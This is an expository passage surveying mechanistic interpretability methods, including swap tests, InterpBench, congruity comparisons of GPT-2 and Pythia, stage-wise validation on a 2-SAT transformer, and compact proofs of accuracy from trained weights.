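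Researchers can also run the same search on a network with random weights. If the score is just as high, as it was for the eight-layer maps, it is not evidence of what training produced. The linear maps did much better by this standard. But the control would probably miss parasite features, because the direction that steers verbs towards the plural exists only after training. Testing deliberately absurd algorithms on the trained network is more useful for detecting these features. If the search also succeeds with an algorithm in which gender controls verbs, its success with a plausible algorithm is weaker evidence that the network uses that algorithm.

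Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the whole network, including a causal reason for leaving out each part it omits. They also consider accepting several explanations, as long as each works well for predicting and controlling the network. Physicists similarly use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same results. This comparison fits logic-gate labels that differ only on impossible inputs better than it fits rival locations for a variable, because an engineer who wants to remove the variable has to know which units to change.

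In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) also treat alignment with an algorithm as necessary but not sufficient, and instead compare networks without naming an algorithm.

### Does everything compute everything?

The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this problem in 1988. He argued that if computing only requires a match between physical states and a program's states, almost any object computes almost anything. For example, a rock passes through a series of physical states as it warms and cools. If we pair the first with the program's first state, the second with its second, and so on, the rock counts as having run the program. John Searle made a similar argument in 1992.

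David Chalmers replied that this match between a rock and a program is too easy to achieve. A real implementation needs separate physical parts for the program's variables, and those parts must also behave correctly in situations that didn't occur. The rock fails because the match doesn't specify what the rock would have done with a different input.

The swap test imposes both of Chalmers' requirements. It assigns variables to separate parts of the translated state, and it checks what would have happened if one of them had been different. Even these requirements don't rule out unwanted algorithms when the map is unrestricted, so Geiger, Harding and Icard see the theorem of Sutter, Minder and colleagues as a stronger version of the old argument.

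They accept the conclusion but limit its importance. On their account, a network implements an algorithm relative to a chosen class of maps, and if every map is allowed, it implements a great many algorithms. They don't regard this as empty, because a successful map gives real control over the network, in that making the translated change produces the output the algorithm predicts. The changes also behave like settings of separate variables, as *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines them. Changes to different variables can happen in either order, and a new change to the same variable replaces the old one.

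Finding that a network implements an algorithm doesn't automatically explain the network's behaviour. Geiger, Harding and Icard think it would be hard to ask for more than the swap test if we only wanted to understand a fixed list of inputs and outputs. But we usually also want to predict what the network will do with new inputs or after more training.

Suppose a child solves hierarchical equality with pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. If the child works out `left` and `right` and compares them, the same method should work for arrows pointing up or down, as long as the child can tell the arrows apart. If the child fails with the arrows, we would doubt that they ever used this method. An algorithm found through a map that fits only the tested inputs gives us no basis for predicting what the network will do with new ones.

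Geiger, Harding and Icard cite some evidence that algorithms found with linear maps support predictions. Variables found this way helped predict how language models would perform on altered versions of a task. In one task, the model has to say whether a price lies between two numbers, and the altered version might give the price in Turkish lira. On this view, researchers should prefer linear maps where they predict new behaviour better, not because they have a special philosophical status. The best class of maps may differ between tasks and between brains and artificial networks.

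## Comparing networks and proving what their weights compute

A swap test can succeed because the alignment map performs the computation attributed to the network, so a high score with one map is weak evidence that a trained network runs a hand-built algorithm. Researchers can get evidence that depends less on the map by testing their methods on networks with known circuits, comparing two networks directly, checking an algorithm stage by stage, or proving from the weights how accurate a network must be.

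### Ordinary-looking weights with a known circuit

Compiled transformers have known circuits, but nearly all their weights are zero, so a search method that works on them may fail on trained networks. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained new transformers to implement the same circuits with more ordinary weights.

They started from interchange intervention training, an existing method in which the researcher assigns each step of an algorithm to a component of the new network, such as an attention head. Training then penalises the network whenever it fails a swap test on one of these components.

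This leaves a loophole, because training never swaps the components outside the circuit. Suppose the algorithm computes 3x + 2, and the network adds up three components that hold 3x + 2, x and −x. Only the first belongs to the circuit. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 4, the swaps give:

| Component swapped | Values of the three components | Output | Algorithm's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
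| None | 5, 1, −1 | 5 | 5 |
| First | 14, 1, −1 | 14 | 14 |
| Second | 5, 4, −1 | 8 | 5 |

The network is always accurate and passes every swap of the first component, but the second component still affects the output. Gupta and colleagues prevented this with a stricter version that also swaps components outside the circuit and penalises any change in the output.

Their benchmark has 86 such transformers, of which 85 carry out compiled programs and one carries out a simplified version of the name-task circuit. The 16 main models were trained until every swap inside the circuit matched the algorithm and no swap outside it had any effect, at least on the validation data. Networks trained without the stricter rule often had influential components outside the circuit. In the one example that Gupta and colleagues plot, the distribution of the new weights is much closer to that of a normally trained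 network than the distribution of the compiled weights is.

The circuits also passed a test in which the researchers replaced each component's activation with its average. When they used zero instead, some components outside the circuit did affect the output. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely correct, although setting activations to zero is unreliable for the reasons seen in the quadrant networks.

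Even in a perfect circuit of this kind, we know the layout better than we know what each part does. Training fixes which head passes the swap test for a variable, but that head could still carry only the values used to compute the variable.

### What the benchmark says about search methods

Gupta and colleagues used the 16 main models to compare five methods for finding circuits. One of them, ACDC, intervenes on connections to see which matter. Subnetwork probing learns which components it can mask, and edge attribution patching estimates each connection's effect from gradients.

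ACDC clearly outperformed subnetwork probing. An earlier comparison had found no significant difference between the two, but it relied mostly on hand-derived circuits, which may be incomplete. Edge attribution patching did poorly in its basic form, but a variant that uses integrated gradients, which combine gradients from several points, did about as well as ACDC.

This ranking may partly reflect how the benchmark was built. The models had very small gradients, possibly because training continued until their scores were perfect, and this would handicap methods that depend on gradients. The models are also tiny, and each performs only one task. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on such simple networks will not give faithful results on large language models. That is plausible for ACDC, but a gradient method could fail here because the gradients are so small, a problem that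 doesn't apply to ordinary networks.

### Comparing two networks without naming their algorithm

Known circuits help researchers test their methods, but nobody has a list of candidate algorithms for most of what a language model does. Sun and Toneva therefore ask whether two networks run the same algorithm without specifying what that algorithm is. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They compare whole families of networks because a single network may fit several algorithms.

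The definition works only at a chosen level of detail. Sun and Toneva prove that if any level is allowed, two networks with the same outputs always share an interpretation, because both fit the one-step "algorithm" that maps input directly to output.

Nobody can list every network that implements an algorithm, so they approximate the comparison with a procedure called congruity:

1. Make two variants of each network by changing components that don't affect its behaviour on the task.
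2. Record the hidden states of all the variants.
3. Check whether the first network's two variants are at least as similar to each other as one of them is to a variant of the second network.
4. Make the same check starting from the second network.
5. Repeat with new variants, and let p₁ and p₂ be the proportions of "yes" answers in steps 3 and 4.

The final score is

congruity = 1 − |p₁ + p₂ − 1|

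If the two families are indistinguishable, each check has an even chance of either result, so p₁ and p₂ are both about 0.5 and congruity is about 1. If variants always resemble their own family more, p₁ and p₂ are both 1 and congruity is 0. Proportions of 0.6 and 0.5 give a congruity of 0.9, while 0.95 and 1 give 0.05.

To measure similarity, Sun and Toneva look for the linear map that best turns one set of hidden states into the other. They do this in both directions and use the larger error:

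d(H₁, H₂) = max(min_A ‖AH₁ − H₂‖, min_B ‖H₁ − BH₂‖)

Here H₁ and H₂ are the hidden states, and A and B are linear maps constrained not to lengthen any vector. The quadrant networks show why both directions matter. Subtracting relu(−x) from relu(x) gives x, so apart from a constant, a linear map can produce the compressed network's activations from the original's. No linear map can do the reverse, because it would have to compute relu(x) from x, which is the step the compressed network lacks.

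The congruity formula can give a nearly perfect score to two families that are easy to tell apart. This can happen when one family's hidden states form a tight cluster and the other family's are scattered widely around it. Members of the first family are always closest to each other, so p₁ is 1. Members of the second are closer to the cluster than to each other, so p₂ is near 0. The sum is about 1, which makes congruity nearly perfect. It therefore helps to look at p₁ and p₂ separately as well.

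### Six ways to recognise a permutation

Sun and Toneva first tried congruity on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it by hand. Four begin by sorting the list, and one of these then checks whether odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates, for example by counting how many smaller numbers each entry has. With lists of three, these two examples work as follows:

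| List | Sorted | Do odd and even alternate? | Smaller numbers for each entry | Are the counts all different? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | Yes | 2, 0, 1 | Yes |
| 1, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 2 | No | 0, 1, 1 | No |

They wrote the algorithms in RASP, compiled them, and used the strict training method of Gupta and colleagues to make 100 variants of each. The variants had two to six layers, two to eight attention heads, and embeddings of 32 to 2,048 dimensions. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate.

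Congruity was high between variants of the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between the sorting and counting algorithms. The score therefore stayed high despite large changes in layout but fell when the steps changed. The 0.43 average makes sense because the sorting algorithms share only their first stage.

This test was favourable because strict training held every variant to a circuit chosen in advance. Networks that find the same algorithm independently might differ more.

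### GPT-2 and Pythia

For language models, Sun and Toneva used the name task. Earlier researchers had found that the small and medium versions of GPT-2 use one circuit for it and Pythia models of different sizes use another. To make ten variants of each model, Sun and Toneva replaced the outputs of attention heads outside the known circuit with outputs from a sentence with the two names swapped. They then compared hidden states on 200 sentences.

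Congruity averaged 0.13 between the two families and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. If the score is right, researchers could study the name task in Pythia-160M and apply what they learn to Pythia-2.8B, which is more than 17 times as large. Earlier circuit studies had reached the same conclusion about these two models.

The result agrees with the known circuits, but it doesn't show that congruity detected them, because GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in architecture and training data. A score that reflected only the model family would give the same pattern. Two pairs fit the pattern less well. Congruity was raised between Pythia-160M and GPT-2 medium, and between Pythia-410M and GPT-2 small, and Sun and Toneva can only guess why.

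They also compared two tasks within GPT-2, predicting the next token in ordinary text and naming a word's part of speech after a few examples. Congruity was 0.48 over all next tokens and significantly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which depend heavily on grammar. It was no different from the average for articles and prepositions.

### What linear similarity can miss

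Two networks can run the same steps but encode a variable in ways that linear maps can't convert in both directions. The compressed Tracr program for sorting is a likely example, since it seemed to replace a one-hot code with a single number. A linear map can turn the code into the number but not the number back into the code, so the measure would exaggerate the difference between the two versions. Sun and Toneva likewise warn that linear maps may describe curved representations badly.

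Networks with similar hidden states can also run different algorithms. Sun and Toneva prove an upper limit on how far apart two interpretations can be, given the similarity of the networks' hidden states. The limit grows with the variety of networks that implement each interpretation. A vague algorithm has very different implementations, so the limit becomes loose, and similar hidden states are only weak evidence that the interpretations are close.

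Even a perfect congruity score would not show which algorithm the networks share. It could save work by letting researchers extend an explanation of one network to another, but they would still have to explain the first network by other means.

### Checking every stage and the whole chain

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose a stricter way to check a named algorithm. They divide the network and the algorithm into the same number of stages. One set of functions translates activations into the algorithm's variables, and another set translates the variables back into activations. Four checks then apply at every stage:

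| What the algorithm replaces | Check on the variables | Check on the output |
|---|---|---|
| One stage | Starting from the network's own state, the algorithm's next value matches the network's | The network gives the same answer with this stage replaced |
| All stages so far | Starting from the input, the algorithm's value matches the network's | The network gives the same answer after the algorithm has done all the work so far |

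An interpretation's error on a check is the share of inputs on which it fails.

The stages need to be checked both individually and as a whole chain. Errors can accumulate across stages, so if each of five stages fails on 4% of inputs, the whole chain could fail on as many as 20%. Single-stage checks also start from the network's own state, so they don't test how a stage handles the algorithm's earlier mistakes. Checking only the whole chain can miss a wrong intermediate value that happens not to affect the answer.

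Palumbo and colleagues point out that the usual swap test, interchange intervention accuracy, compares outputs but never directly compares the intermediate values. For example, when x is positive, any swap that copies x also copies 1/x, so the test can't distinguish an algorithm that stores x from one that stores 1/x. The check on variables can distinguish them if the translation must be linear. An unrestricted translation could compute the reciprocal, which is again the problem of overly flexible maps.

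### A network that tries every assignment

Palumbo and colleagues applied the checks to a two-layer transformer that they had trained on a logic problem called 2-SAT. The input is a formula such as

(x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂)

and the network has to say whether some assignment of "true" and "false" to the variables makes the whole formula true. Their formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables, and the network was 99.76% accurate.

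In the first layer, attention at the second variable of each clause goes mainly to the clause's two variables, so the residual stream there represents the whole clause. The second layer then tests assignments. Only 34 of its 512 hidden units have a real effect on the answer, and all of them push it towards "satisfiable". Each responds to formulas that certain assignments make true, and one strongly active unit is enough to make the model answer "satisfiable".

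Computer scientists know much more efficient methods for 2-SAT than trying every assignment. But five variables have only 2⁵ = 32 assignments, and the network had room to cover them all. Someone looking only for an efficient textbook algorithm would have looked for the wrong stages.

The researchers described the 34 units in two ways. The simpler description gives each unit a list of assignments and predicts that it will be active if any of them satisfies the formula. The other uses decision trees, which also allow for assignments that make a unit less active. The errors below are the upper ends of 95% confidence intervals:

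| Check | Simple lists | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting which of the 34 units are active | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Replacing everything up to those units | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Replacing the whole network | 0.3% | 1.3% |

A prediction in the first row counts as wrong if it misses even one unit. The simple lists were much worse at describing the network's internal state but slightly better at reproducing its answers, so a researcher who measured only the answers would have preferred the less accurate description of that state.

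The first layer passed its check on variables perfectly once the researchers ignored the order of the two variables in a clause. Replacing it with idealised clauses still changed 4.2% of the network's answers, so the real activations must contain something that the clauses leave out. Palumbo and colleagues had to set active hidden units to 2, four times the threshold for counting as active. Without that boost, 13.5% of answers changed with the simple lists and 24.9% with the decision trees. The strength of a unit's activation evidently matters, although the algorithm records only whether the unit is on or off.

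The researchers also tested the account of modular addition by Nanda and colleagues, in which the network adds angles. It passed with an error of at most 0.03%, but only under a generous rule that treated two values in the middle stage as equal if they had the same effect on everything downstream. When the researchers instead rounded the values to one decimal place, the error was 100%. The results support the account's predictions about answers much more than its exact description of the middle stage.

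Redundancy can still undermine these checks because a second component can hide the damage caused by a bad description of the first, as with the backup heads in GPT-2. Palumbo and colleagues sketch a check that replaces several components at once, but it would be inefficient to run in its current form.

They also suggest, without testing it, that an ideal interpretation would compile back into the network's exact weights. That would be too strict for comparisons with hand-built circuits, since swapping two hidden units would break the match. Their weaker version requires only that the compiled network have the same architecture and number of parameters.

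For a hand-built network, a researcher can go further and prove a match on every input. *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (2024) does this for a transformer constructed to run DPLL, a standard search procedure for logic problems that tries values and backtracks after a contradiction. The proof shows that the transformer goes through the same states as DPLL on every formula of a given size. It was feasible because the weights were chosen to make the transformer follow DPLL. A proof about trained weights would also have to account for anything else that training put in them.

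### Proving accuracy from trained weights

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned explanations of trained networks into guarantees of accuracy. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one attention head and no MLP, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. On average, attention grows by a factor of 3.44 each time a number increases by 1. In the list 40, 40, 40, 41, the 41 therefore gets 3.44/(3.44 + 3), or 53%, of the attention, slightly more than the three 40s combined. If the factor were below 3, the 40s would together get more attention than the 41.

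A proof consists of a calculation on the weights and a general argument that its result can never exceed the network's true accuracy. The simplest calculation runs the network on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 lists. This gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of the network. An explanation makes shortcuts possible:

| Method | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
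|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check only simplified lists | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also group smaller numbers and bound parts separately | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also approximate the attention scores by their main pattern | 2²² | 67.5% |

The second method relies on attention producing a weighted average. If the network is right on certain lists made up of the largest number, the last number and at most one other, it must also be right on the more varied lists that those lists came from. This cuts the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points.

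The third method relies on the finding that the attention a number receives depends on its size and hardly at all on which number is attending to it. The method can therefore treat all sufficiently small numbers together, assuming that each does as much damage as the worst of them. The last method doesn't save any operations for a network of this size, but the computation it needs should grow more slowly in some respects as networks get larger.

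The general argument holds for any weights, so a mistaken explanation can produce a low guarantee but not a false one. That makes the guarantee a useful measure of the explanation. A high guarantee is evidence of understanding only if the calculation is short, because running the network on every list also gives a high guarantee and requires no understanding.

### The price of what remains unexplained

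The proof has to assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues compare this to ablation, except that the unexplained parts take whatever values would do the most harm.

Much of the loss can come from treating related quantities as independent. Suppose one part of a score is 10 when a number is small and 0 when it is large, while a second part does the opposite. The total is always 10, but adding the minimum of each part gives a guarantee of only 0. One remedy is to move the predictable share of the second part into the first before taking the minimums. In the third method, this change alone raised the average guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2%.

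More faithful explanations also gave tighter guarantees for proofs of the same length. In each network, one pattern in the attention scores was about 620 times as strong as the next strongest. Proofs that approximated the scores by this pattern gave tighter guarantees for networks where it was more dominant.

The hardest problem is noise without any known structure. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, and approximating the product by its main pattern leaves only a small error. But when the researchers approximated each matrix separately, they had to assume that the four errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude too large, which made the guarantee worthless.

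A hundred errors of size 0.1 with random signs typically add up to about 1, but without information about the signs, a proof must allow for a total of 10. Each further layer can multiply this gap. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. They suggest future work could settle for estimates of typical behaviour instead of strict guarantees.

The method has not been shown to work at a scale close to that of a language model. The researchers could check every input only for lists of up to four numbers, though they also tested 604 networks with other list lengths. None of these networks had MLPs or layer normalisation, and even for these simpler networks the researchers found no efficient way to verify the copying step.

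### An MLP that approximates an integral

Short proofs about MLPs are hard to write because each ReLU may be on or off. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that even the well-known accounts of modular addition lacked a short explanation of how the MLP works. Nanda and colleagues described what the MLP's output should be without explaining how its units produce it. Zhong and colleagues described the Pizza's MLP by going through all its inputs, which is no shorter than running it on each one.

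The study instead treats the MLP as performing numerical integration, which estimates the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles. The mathematics is simple for an idealised Pizza. On one circle, let the sum of the two points have length r and angle t, so that 2t is the angle of the right answer. Suppose a hidden unit with phase φ receives r·cos(t − φ) and has an output weight of cos(θ_c − 2φ) for the answer c. With N units whose phases are evenly spaced around the circle, the score for c is

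Σ relu(r cos(t − φ)) · cos(θ_c − 2φ)

≈ (N/2π) ∫ relu(r cos(t − φ)) · cos(θ_c − 2φ) dφ

= (N/3π) · r · cos(2t − θ_c)

Each unit provides one rectangle, and the integral covers a full turn of φ. The result is the Pizza score from the section on modular addition, including its extra factor proportional to r. The doubled angle 2t accounts for the folding.

One formula now describes what all the units do together, regardless of their number or order. A proof based on it would need to bound the gap between the sum and the integral, instead of running the MLP on every pair of numbers. Zhong and colleagues found 44 units folding a single circle. If that many units were evenly spaced, the gap would be less than 1% of the highest score. Trained units have less regular phases and strengths, so the gap would be larger, and a proof would have to assume that all of it hurts the network's performance.

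### Two accounts of group operations

Compact proofs can also help compare rival explanations of the same weights. McCracken and colleagues describe a dispute about networks that learn to combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging a set of objects. Like modular addition, this is a group operation, which combines any two elements into a third according to certain rules. In 2023 researchers reported that the networks represent each permutation as a matrix and multiply the matrices. Stander and colleagues later analyzed networks trained under the same conditions and found circuits based on cosets instead.

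One example of a coset here is the set of all permutations that move the first object to third place. If one permutation moves the first object to fourth place and the next moves whatever is in fourth place to third, their combination belongs to this coset. A few such facts are enough to identify the answer.

The two accounts are related because each entry of the standard matrix for a permutation indicates whether the permutation belongs to a particular coset. For example, the entry in row 3, column 1 is 1 exactly when the permutation moves the first object to third place. The accounts can still suggest different intermediate values, and one may explain the trained weights better than the other.

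In 2024 Wu and colleagues used a compact proof to check an explanation of networks trained on group operations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites that work and a 2025 study by Jaburi and colleagues as part of a general method for judging explanations, regardless of how researchers found them. The method turns each explanation into a program that calculates a guaranteed accuracy from the weights. The guarantee measures how accurate the explanation is, and the length of the calculation measures how simple the explanation is.

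There are only 120 × 120 = 14,400 pairs of permutations of five objects, so a computer can easily test every input. A shorter proof saves little time here and is mainly useful for showing how much of the network the explanation captures.
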